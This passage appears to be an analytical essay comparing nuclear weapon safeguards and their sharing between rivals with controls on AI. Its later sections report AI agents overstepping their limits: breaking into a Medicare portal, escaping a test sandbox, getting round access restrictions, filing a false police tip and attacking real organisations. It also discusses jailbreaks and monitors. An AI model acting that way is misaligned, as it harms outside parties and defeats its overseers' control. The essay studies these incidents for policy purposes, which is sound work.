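The most disputed gap concerns the Minuteman, the American long-range missile based in underground silos, which grew to a force of 1,000 in the 1960s. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, charged in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the missile's coded lock had been a formality for years. According to Blair, the Air Force set the code to eight zeros because it worried more about delaying an ordered launch than about an unauthorized one. He wrote the essay after asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary when the missiles entered service, what he had believed about the locks at the time.

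The House Armed Services Committee eventually asked the Pentagon whether the Minuteman launch code had been 00000000. The Pentagon replied that the military had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered by citing Air Force manuals. In each launch control center, the crew had to "enable" the missiles from a panel with eight small code wheels before turning the launch keys. According to a 1973 manual, the wheels would normally be at 00000000, and the launch checklist of the time had the crew turn the enable switch without first entering anything. The 1978 manual was the first to mention unlock codes, which crews would receive only as part of a launch order and enter on a new panel.

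The denial does not address Blair's main point, that before 1977 a crew needed no outside information to unlock its missiles. The denial might still be literally true if the Air Force regarded eight zeros as the panel's resting position and not as a code. The official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977 supports Blair's point, describing the new panels as a way to end the control center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the center. For about six years after the 1971 agreement, then, the crew's discipline was the main barrier to an unauthorized launch.

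According to the same history, the command made the change because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining crews would work more frequent shifts, and the command proposed to let one crew member sleep on duty. This would weaken the two-person rule, so the command needed a technical safeguard to compensate. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty anyway. Bellovin instead writes that officials had recognized the danger from insiders by the early 1970s and fitted controls to bombers and missiles for that reason. Both motives may have played a part, but neither depended on the Soviet Union.

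### The Drell panel

In 1990, after the press reported safety problems with several weapons, the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, to review the American stockpile. The Panel on Nuclear Weapons Safety (1990) found that 52% of the weapons had enhanced nuclear detonation safety, the design built around strong and weak links. The rest did not meet the criteria that Walske had set 22 years earlier. Only 25% had insensitive high explosive, which the United States had introduced in 1979.

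Engineers had known how to improve the older weapons since 1973, but the government did not begin modifying them until 1984. A presidential task group called this delay distressing in 1985. The panel attributed it largely to the limited budget for refitting old weapons and the priority given to producing new ones. Defense Department policy was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which left the department about as much discretion as the pledge's phrase "as it deems necessary" left the government.

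The worst case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers on runway alert. Its warhead lacked modern safety features against accidental detonation, and specialists feared that a fire during an engine-start drill, or a crash by another aircraft, might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The warnings dated from 1974, and Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* includes a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission from about that time on the safety of the aircraft-delivered weapons then in the stockpile. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney took the missile off the alert bombers in June 1990, after the concern became public.

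In 1983 the government knowingly chose performance over a safety feature in the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II submarine missile. It decided against insensitive explosive because the extra weight would have required a modest cut in each warhead's yield, a loss of perhaps 10% of the missile's range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. Officials judged the safety gain minor because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. The panel was less sure, since the warheads sat around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate if a crew dropped the missile while loading it. Attaching the warheads after the missile was in its launch tube would have removed the loading danger without reducing the missile's range.

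The panel also reported that the laboratories had recently begun to model accidents in three dimensions. Their older two-dimensional calculations had understated the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation for some warheads. A government could therefore have judged in good faith that its safeguards were sufficient, as Article 1 allowed, and been wrong.

Improvements did follow. A 1989 government report posted by The Black Vault describes refits of several bombs to improve safety and control, and the early retirement of an older submarine missile's warhead. According to Mello, retirements had resolved most of the panel's concerns by 1995. The end of the Cold War made many of those retirements possible.

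The panel justified its recommendations by Walske's criteria, departmental directives and earlier American reviews, and its unclassified findings never mention the 1971 agreement. This is only weak evidence that the agreement had no influence, because much of the record is still secret. Officials could have credited Article 1 in the statements that a law required them to send Congress on how proposed nuclear weapons programs would affect arms control. But GAO's *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement* (1977), an audit for Congress, judged the first two sets unsatisfactory.

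### Submarines, Minot and the missile crews

American missile submarines had no coded control for two decades after the agreement. The order to launch came from outside, but the Drell panel noted that the crew did not physically need any outside information to launch. The safeguard was a procedure that required several keys and most of the crew. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), which relied on BBC reporting, a commission under President George H. W. Bush decided to end the exemption, and every submarine missile had coded control by 1997. The commission's report remains largely classified. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from the nuclear-security organization NTI, describes the commission's mandate as testing whether the command system could both prevent unauthorized use and ensure timely launches when authorized.

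New hardware did not prevent later lapses by people. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 without noticing that they carried live nuclear warheads. The bomber stood overnight without the guard that such weapons require and flew to Louisiana the next day. Nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. The warheads' own safety devices meant there was little danger of a nuclear explosion, but several successive custody checks had failed.

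A few years later, Air Force investigators found that missile officers had been cheating on their monthly certification exams. NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* reports that 92 officers lost their certification. The duty in Article 1 to "maintain" organizational arrangements applies most directly to cases like these. Even so, American investigators found the failures and American officials punished them.

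### The Soviet record

We can hardly test the Soviet side in the same way. Podvig found almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents and had to rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Kramer's approximate dates for the first Soviet electronic locks range from before the agreement to a few years after it, but he traces the locks to the Cuban crisis.

Some precautions clearly came from accidents. After two armed missiles exploded in their silos in 1967, the rocket forces reduced the danger with stricter procedures, such as attaching a warhead only after the missile was in its silo and fueled. The navy was less careful. In September 1977, sailors in Kamchatka damaged the fuel tanks of an armed missile while loading it onto a submarine. The missile caught fire and exploded, and its warhead landed undamaged in the water. In 1990, the Drell panel worried about the same kind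 of loading accident with Trident.

Soviet planners in the 1980s also discussed a system that would order retaliation automatically if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. One proposal was to switch it on in a crisis and warn the adversary. Podvig reports that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated in this mode, so a person would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. He gives no sign that the 1971 agreement influenced them. He also doubts that the evidence can show whether Soviet institutions learned from their accidents.

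### What an unchecked promise can do

Each government had reasons of its own to guard its weapons. An accidental explosion would most likely kill its own citizens, and a rogue commander might drag it into a war it did not want. Suppose that a set of safeguards costs a government 2 units, reduces the danger to itself by 3 and reduces the danger to its rival by 4. Suppose also that giving up a type of missile under an arms limit costs a government 2 units of military advantage and is worth 4 to its rival. These invented numbers give the following payoffs to one government, and the rival faces the same choice:

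| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Government keeps its promise** | Safeguards: 5; arms limit: 2 | Safeguards: 1; arms limit: −2 |
| **Government breaks its promise** | Safeguards: 4; arms limit: 4 | Safeguards: 0; arms limit: 0 |

Whatever its rival does, a government does one unit better by keeping a promise about safeguards and two units better by cheating on an arms limit. Both governments would still prefer mutual compliance with an arms limit to mutual cheating, so each needs a way to detect cheating. The 1972 limits on missiles and missile defenses, described in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, relied on "national technical means of verification", such as satellites, and both sides promised not to interfere with them. Article 1 could work without verification because neither side had much to gain from cheating.

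The same reasoning implies that the promise adds little, because a government that gains from guarding its weapons will do so anyway. A promise would matter for safeguards that cost a government more than they are worth to it, but less than they are worth to both countries together. In the example the joint benefit is 7, so these are safeguards costing between 3 and 7. At a cost of 5, the payoffs become identical to those of the arms limit and each side is again tempted to cheat. A duty that each side defines for itself is weakest in such cases. Coded control on submarines may have been one, since an unauthorized launch would have hit the Soviet Union first, while the codes would have made communications and launches less certain for the American Navy.

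The table treats each government as a single decision-maker, but much of the resistance to American safeguards came from within the armed forces. The best argument for the pledge may therefore be its effect within the American government. An official who wanted money for better locks could tell the budget office that the United States had a legal duty to improve them. This is plausible, but no public record shows that the argument ever succeeded.

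A pledge might also show a rival that a government takes the danger seriously, but a careless government can sign one as easily as a careful one. Western governments were skeptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, even though, according to Podvig, the promise reflected the fact that Moscow had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike on American strategic forces.

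Supporters can also argue that small promises lead to larger ones, but the 1971 agreement is weak evidence for this. It came eight months before the first missile limits, when negotiations on those limits were already well advanced. The arms control lawyers Bunn and Rhinelander argue that matching unilateral measures can serve temporarily until formal treaties become politically possible. The clearest example came in 1991, when Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced withdrawals of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty. These were specific actions, and each side could see some of what the other did. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) finds that modest, clearly defined agreements to give notice of missile launches have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems often fail. This finding supports Article 4 of the 1971 agreement more than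 Article 1, which is modest but not clearly defined.

Critics can reply that a promise without a standard, a deadline or an inspection commits a government to nothing, and that the government can cite it instead of acting. The wording allowed eleven years to pass between the fixes becoming known and the first refits, although nobody appears to have used the pledge to justify the delay.

Safeguards can also make riskier practices seem acceptable. Permissive action links made American commanders more willing to disperse weapons in a crisis, and the new Minuteman panel allowed a crew member to sleep on duty. Article 1 also left each side free to keep missiles ready for launch within minutes. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch" (quoted in National Security Archive 2019).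 A government could improve its locks every year, as promised, and still run that risk. Podvig thinks technical and organizational measures can reduce the danger only so far, because any military or political value nuclear weapons have depends on a credible risk that someone will use them.

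## How did rivals share safeguards without exposing their weapons?

If an American or Soviet missile crew had gone rogue, the rival country would have been endangered first. Each government therefore had a reason to want its rival's safeguards to work, and even to help improve them. But helping was risky, because explaining how a lock resists tampering gives listeners some idea of how to defeat it, and asking for advice about a lock means describing the weapon it will go into. Article 1 avoided this trade-off by requiring each side to look after only its own weapons.

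In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, used archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases and find out why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with some rivals but not others. His explanation depends mainly on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other, according to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI.

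Some safeguards are simple ideas that a state can adopt without seeing a foreign weapon. Under the two-person rule, for example, nobody may be alone with a warhead, and an army can write that into its regulations. A modern permissive action link (PAL) is harder to share because its strength depends on where the lock sits among the weapon's other parts and how it responds to tampering. Building one takes tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. To transfer it, engineers from both countries would have to work through real design problems together, and each side would learn something about how the other's weapons work and fail. Ding argues that this takes sustained technical cooperation and a high degree of trust.

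Crossing complexity with trust gives four combinations. The four cases fall into three of them, since none pairs a simple safeguard with close trust:

| Recipient | Period | Safeguard at issue | Trust between engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Two-person rule and the idea of a coded lock | Low | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | PALs | Low | Not shared |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | PALs | Low | Not shared |
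| Russia | 1994–2007 | Warhead safety and security techniques | High | Shared |

### The Soviet Union: a speech in Ann Arbor

On 19 December 1962 John McNaughton, general counsel of the US Department of Defense, spoke at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The Michigan Daily (1962), the University of Michigan's student newspaper, reported that he described several kinds of restraint that the United States was practicing unilaterally. One was meant to prevent the unauthorized or unintended firing of a nuclear weapon. McNaughton divided the safeguards against this into administrative ones ("you may not") and physical ones ("you can not"). His main administrative example was the two-person rule.

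The phrase "you can not" conveys the basic idea of the PAL without revealing anything about circuits or codes. Kennedy had ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe only six months earlier, so McNaughton was describing a policy already under way. Nine years later, Article 1 made the same distinction between "organizational" and "technical" arrangements.

Americans also raised these ideas with Soviet scientists through Pugwash, an international network of scientists and public figures who meet informally to discuss reducing the risk of war. The Americans reportedly passed on a film about the two-person rule. A later Soviet article on electronic locks suggests that the idea of coded locks had reached Moscow.

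It is hard to tell how much difference this made. Kramer traces the first Soviet electronic locks to the Cuban missile crisis, which took place less than two months before McNaughton spoke, so Soviet leaders may not have needed his suggestion. The two-person rule was hardly new to them either, since the Soviet Union split control of its warheads among several organizations. Still, the United States was willing to share a safeguard with its main enemy at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, and could do so with almost no risk to its own weapons.

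### China: requests for a lock

In 1982, years before Ding's case begins, Chinese weapons scientists asked Harold Agnew for help with PALs. Agnew, the physicist who had seen in 1960 that Sandia's switch could serve as a lock, was visiting China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. He took the request to Washington. According to Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Department of Energy officials refused on the grounds that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. Hecker directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and promoted the later exchanges with China, so he is well informed but not neutral.

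The legal argument against advising China was weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and from helping non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire them. China counted as a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. Advice about a lock for weapons China already had would not have given it another weapon or control over one.

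American and Chinese weapons scientists began to meet more often in the 1990s. Ding counts nine American laboratory visits in the period. On one of them, in June 1990, five Americans visited Lop Nur and several of China's weapons laboratories. Their hosts knew that only two of them were full-fledged weapons scientists and that the other three had ties to American intelligence analysis, but gave them extraordinary access anyway.

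The Americans found signs that China needed the help. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had built its weapons mainly for reliability and relied on careful handling for safety. Its designers had apparently not made the weapons one-point safe or introduced insensitive high explosive. On his first trip to China that March, Hecker visited a civilian nuclear institute where security practices were lax or nonexistent.

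China asked for PAL technology again, and the Clinton administration refused. American officials feared that explaining the locks would reveal too much about the design of American warheads. They also feared it would teach the Chinese to "pick U.S. nuclear locks", which would be dangerous if China ever captured or stole an American weapon. Ding also describes Chinese worries, since China had its own secrets to protect and a much smaller arsenal.

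Safety was also hard to separate from performance. Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation in October 1994 that they wanted a few more nuclear tests before a test ban, for safety improvements. That same week, without telling their guests, they conducted a test at Lop Nur. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose history of Chinese testing Hecker cites, reports that it demonstrated the principles of a more advanced warhead, a step toward missiles that carry several warheads each. China did not show that it could use insensitive explosive until its last test, in July 1996. Insensitive explosive adds weight, which kept it out of the American W88, and a country that has learned to build lighter warheads can more easily accommodate it. A foreign expert who helped with safety might therefore have helped with performance too.

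Washington allowed cooperation on matters further from the warhead. Hecker had proposed four areas, including weapons safety, but the State Department restricted the program to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Officials from six government bodies, including the Pentagon and the National Security Council, supervised it. They worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to missile and nuclear programs in Pakistan and North Korea. The most important result was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where American and Chinese specialists showed officials how to combine equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material into one system. The specialists could do this without describing a warhead. But under the narrower program, the American laboratories lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons designers, which Hecker had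 hoped to use to reach more sensitive subjects later.

The exchanges ended in 1999 with the Cox Report, in which a House committee investigating China's acquisition of American technology concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information through espionage, but thought China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, because they might be valuable for safety and for command and control. Congress and the administration still discouraged contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the American laboratories for several years.

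An attempt to restart the exchanges stalled over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, who ran Chinese weapons research, wanted a senior American official to state in writing that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, head of the American agency responsible for warheads, could get his government to agree to "legal" but not "beneficial". Cooperation resumed mainly with China's civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding large radioactive sources. Hecker believes Chinese weapons sites benefited indirectly through the civilian institutes, but he can't say how much, because the Americans had lost their direct contacts.

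### Pakistan: the fear of a hidden switch

The treaty was a more serious obstacle to sharing PALs with Pakistan, which first tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Because Pakistan had missed the 1967 cutoff, it counted legally as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and American lawyers objected that sharing PALs might be forbidden assistance. The treaty's text does not settle whether it would be. A lock does not help a government build a bomb, but it may let the government deploy bombs it would otherwise be afraid to take out of storage, and a lawyer could reasonably call that help in acquiring a usable weapon.

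Pakistani officials also objected, fearing that an American lock would contain a hidden backdoor that the United States could use to disable their weapons in a war. American assurances could not have removed this fear, because Pakistan's engineers could not fully inspect a device that they did not understand well enough to build.

The United States instead helped Pakistan with security around its weapons, without supplying the locks themselves. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had secretly spent about $100 million since 2001 on aid such as helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training for Pakistani guards. American officials believed that Pakistan had developed its own version of the locks. Building its own locks let Pakistan avoid a foreign backdoor, but their quality then depended on its own engineers.

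### Russia: engineers who already knew each other

In December 1994 the United States and Russia signed an agreement, later known as the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, to share technical information on the safety and security of nuclear warheads. Ding's account of the exchange runs to 2007. The information was unclassified, but it concerned the warheads themselves, a subject American officials had kept off the agenda with China.

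It followed two years of work between the two countries' weapons laboratories. Hecker first visited the Russian institutes in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the laboratories began with joint scientific research, which he calls "always the best place to start to build trust". By the time they turned to warhead safety, the scientists had learned which questions their counterparts could answer and which would cause trouble. They also met as equals. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so neither side expected the other to gain much more from a conversation than it gave. China, by comparison, had conducted 45 or 46.

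Alongside the scientific contact, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in Russia and other former Soviet states through the Nunn-Lugar program, which Congress created in late 1991 with up to $400 million for its first year. The program regularly took Americans to sites that would have been closed to them during the Cold War, but Russia still decided which sites they could enter. In 2001 GAO reviewed a related Department of Energy program to protect Russian nuclear material and found that Russia had not given Americans access to about 100 of some 250 buildings that needed better security. Russian officials were most reluctant to grant access at the weapons laboratories, where visitors might have learned the most.

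The Pentagon partly got around this by supplying fencing for warhead storage sites that its own staff could not enter. A fence helps guards even if the donor never sees it, but the donor has to take the recipient's word that it has been installed. American officials could also hardly advise on a site's weak points without going inside.

### Other explanations for the four cases

The Soviet case counts against the idea that good political relations explain sharing between rivals better than the complexity of the technology does. Washington was more hostile to Moscow in December 1962 than to Beijing in the early 1990s, yet it shared a safeguard with Moscow and refused Beijing. Politics is harder to rule out for the complex technologies. Russia became open to American engineers when it was friendly and short of money, and the Cox Report destroyed what trust there was between American and Chinese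 scientists within months. If trust between engineers rises and falls with relations between governments, it may be how politics affects sharing, rather than a separate cause.

Legal limits explain less about why some states received help and others did not. Russia and China had the same status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty cannot be the reason that Russia got an exchange on warhead safety and China did not. American officials have also found ways around legal limits when they wanted to. In the 1970s they could not give France, an ally, their knowledge of locks and other weapons technology, so French scientists described their own work and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track, a practice known as "negative guidance". The law was a substantial barrier only in Pakistan's case, and Pakistan was also reluctant to accept help.

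The recipient's command system could also matter, because a government that wants tight central control has more use for locks. This explanation fits the Soviet Union, which built its own locks, but not China, which repeatedly asked for PALs and did not get them. Pakistan's case fits almost any explanation, because the technology was complex, trust was low, the lawyers objected and the Pakistanis feared a trick.

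Some of Hecker's evidence complicates Ding's theory. China and Russia have cooperated closely on weapons science since 1992, but Hecker found few references in Russian sources to work on safety or security. The sources may be incomplete, since in 1994 he and his colleagues thought Russia might have helped China with PALs. If the sources are accurate, trust between engineers makes it possible to share a complex safeguard but does not make anyone want to. A simple rule can be conveyed in a speech, but the other side may not believe it is needed. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism with Chinese colleagues in 2004, they replied that it was not a problem in China, and it took several visits and workshops to persuade them to prepare for it.

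Four cases are too few to separate all these influences. The United States was the potential donor in all of them, only one involved a simple safeguard, and in that case nobody can show that the Soviet Union acted because of what it heard. The cases do suggest that enemies can share the idea behind a safeguard, and that former enemies can discuss the details once their engineers know each other. States have found it hard to arrange help with a complex device without that familiarity. In several cases where they could not help with a weapon's lock, they could still help with fences, detectors and training to guard its surroundings.

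### A "Permissive Action Link for AI"

Jason Matheny, a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, has promoted a "Permissive Action Link for AI", an idea that also interested the commission. Under this proposal, the United States would develop a technical safeguard against accidental or unauthorized use of AI and share it with rivals, especially China, because an accident in a rival's system could harm everyone.

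Ding discusses the proposal directly, and his findings suggest that its prospects depend on the kind of safeguard. A rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights is simple enough to pass on in a speech. A lock built into a model or the chips that run it would be more like a PAL in a warhead. Chinese engineers would need to know in detail how it worked before relying on it, and American engineers would need to know a good deal about Chinese systems to adapt it. The recipient might also suspect a backdoor, as Pakistan did. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied building any.

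Sharing is safest when a safeguard stays strong after everyone knows how it works. Cryptographers aim for this by publishing a cipher's design and keeping only the key secret. Some AI safeguards, such as a well-designed system for approving access, could meet the same standard. But a filter that blocks dangerous requests becomes easier to evade once people know exactly what it looks for, so a developer that explained its filter to a rival would face the same problem as the American officials who worried about their locks.

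AI safeguards can also be as hard to separate from performance as Chinese warhead safety was. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully reduces accidents but also makes the model more useful to an army or a company. Hatz cites Stafford and colleagues (2022), who modeled a race to develop a technology and found that investment in safety can increase overall danger by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. They found races between closely matched competitors especially dangerous. Before sharing a safeguard, a donor would have to judge whether its rival would use it to become safer or to move faster.

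The analogy also depends on having a safeguard to share. When McNaughton spoke in 1962, Sandia's engineers had already built the switch the policy relied on. Developers have many partial safeguards for AI models, but no one has yet built a device that does for a model what a PAL does for a warhead. In 1962 the government also owned both the weapons and the designs for locking them, whereas private companies now develop most frontier models and would have commercial reasons to keep their methods from foreign competitors and each other.

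Sharing safeguards is easier for AI in one respect, because AI researchers in the United States and China publish much of their work and read each other's papers, which weapons designers could not do in 1962. That gives them a common technical language, but not the kind of trust that let American and Russian engineers discuss warheads. Even on nuclear security, where the two governments have decades of shared experience, strategic competition has derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026). Only an unofficial dialogue among experts remains. It met in July 2026 at the training center outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

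## What would count as accidental or unauthorized use of an AI model?

Two governments that promised to guard against accidental or unauthorized use of AI would need to agree, at least roughly, on what those terms cover. The 1971 agreement could leave them undefined because a nuclear weapon has one dangerous use, and very few people in either country could legitimately order it. An AI model has many uses, most of them harmless, and millions of people can use one at any time.

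Four cases help test how the nuclear categories "accidental" and "unauthorized" apply to AI. An outsider might steal a model's weights. An employee of the developer might use a model without permission. An AI agent, a model that itself takes actions such as running programs or filling in web forms to carry out a task, might go beyond its instructions. A developer might deliberately publish a model's weights. The table sorts these cases by the ordinary meanings of the words used in 1971.

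| Case | Did a person intend the act? | Did that person have authority? | Nuclear category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider steals the weights and runs the model | Yes | No | Unauthorized |
| Insider uses the model without permission | Yes | No | Unauthorized |
| Agent goes beyond its instructions | No | Nobody ordered it | Accidental |
| Developer publishes the weights | Yes | Usually | Neither |

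### Thieves, insiders and customers

Theft of a model's weights is the closest match to a nuclear danger, but stolen weights are harder to contain than a stolen warhead. The warhead's owner can see that it is missing and try to recover it while the coded lock, if it holds, prevents anyone from using it. A developer may not notice that a thief has copied its weights. The copy works as well as the original, and the thief can pass it on to any number of people.

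The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a Californian group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, told the US Department of Commerce that releasing a model's weights is irreversible and that there is probably no way to regain control of them afterwards. It cited two models whose weights had spread without the developer's consent, Meta's LLaMA-1 and one by the French company Mistral.

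A pledge that copied Article 1 and covered only the "use" of a model would therefore take effect too late. Someone who steals a modern American warhead still has to defeat a lock inside it, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only suitable computers to run them. An AI pledge would have to treat the theft itself as the failure and rely mainly on defenses against theft. MIRI mentioned research on models that would run only on particular chips, which would give stolen weights something like a coded lock, but did not present this as a working safeguard.

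Insider misuse of an AI model resembles a missile officer turning a launch key without an order, but it is harder to recognize because an AI company's staff use its models all day for work. An engineer who asks an internal model to look for security flaws may be doing the job or planning a crime, and the only difference may be the purpose. Misuse by the chief executive is harder still to classify, because a chief executive who uses a model for private ends may not need anyone else's permission within the company.

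Some leaks fall between theft and insider misuse. MIRI pointed out that storing a model's weights in more places gives more people lawful access to them, and that any of those people could share them. Nuclear custody and the two-person rule address the same danger.

Customers have no nuclear counterpart. A customer who is authorized to use a model may trick it into giving help that its developer has forbidden, which is called jailbreaking. A pledge that counted every jailbreak as unauthorized use would put both governments in constant violation, but one that counted none would leave out one of the easiest ways to do deliberate harm with a model.

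### Agents that go beyond their instructions

In June 2026 an internal agent at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI told Australian officials that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that the agent was not believed to have reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked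 Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company emailed the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next day, and the news took nine days to reach Prime Minister Albanese's office. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Albanese criticized the company's response.

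OpenAI itself has published other cases. In July it disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September it released six reports of behavior it called "unexpected or concerning" (ABC News, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, 2026), the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). In October it released four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these incidents "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them for months (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

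Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published its own cases on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites of American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

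In one of Anthropic's cases, from July, a model assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later, and then found the tip marked as spam. Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

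More serious cases came from tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three in which Claude models were instructed to break into a simulated target and told that the simulation had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organizations. When signs emerged that the targets were real, one model recognized this and carried on, another concluded that everything was simulated after all, and a third stopped.

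Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model act as its developers intend. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and called the models' actions misaligned, though it noted that the models had kept to the exercises they were given and never hidden what they did. Anthropic also edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. The model still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm, so a false belief about the setting cannot be the whole explanation.

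No responsible person intended any of this, so by the 1971 meaning these were accidents. But the safeguards against nuclear accidents would not be enough. Strong links work because fires and broken wires produce signals blindly. An agent that meets a barrier may look for another way in, as OpenAI's did after failing at the health institute. Protection against such an agent has to work more like a permissive action link, which must withstand someone trying to get around it. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two barriers is also less safe, because an agent skilled enough to defeat one is more likely to defeat the other.

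An AI agent, unlike a bomb, can also have its developer's permission for a task but lack permission from the owner of a system it enters. OpenAI had authorized the research on medical spending, but the Australian government had not authorized anyone to break into its portal. If a pledge required only the developer's permission, a developer could satisfy it by giving its agents very broad instructions.

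### How often, and how bad?

The rate of these accidents depends heavily on the conditions. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's own incidents. In 9 of those runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

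The two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, whereas the institute deliberately connected the model to the internet with its usual safeguards against hacking off. Carl Walske's 1968 criteria for nuclear weapons dealt with a comparable problem by setting separate limits for normal and abnormal conditions, and a standard for AI agents would need something similar.

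Anthropic thinks the behavior in its hacking tests is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. This is plausible for the worst incidents, but two cases happened outside hacking exercises. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was researching spending, and the model that misled the Philadelphia police was practicing tasks on web pages. The Medicare agent, however, came from a different company and lacked the usual safeguards.

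*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The British institute no longer connects its hacking tests to the internet by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment or unexpectedly gets online, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

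Cutting a model's web access resembles the end of airborne alert in 1968, but it is harder to extend to ordinary service. The Air Force could keep its bombers on the ground and still have a bomber force, but customers want AI agents largely for what they can do on other systems.

Constant use also makes the nuclear "never" unattainable. Suppose customers give an agent a million tasks a day and it does something harmful and unintended in one task in a million. There would be about one accident a day. To have only one in 30 years, roughly the lifetime of a nuclear weapon, the developer would need to cut the rate to about one in 11 billion tasks. These numbers are invented, but even a very low accident rate can cause frequent accidents when a model is widely used. Nuclear designers had an easier problem because a weapon spends almost its whole life in storage, where it should do nothing.

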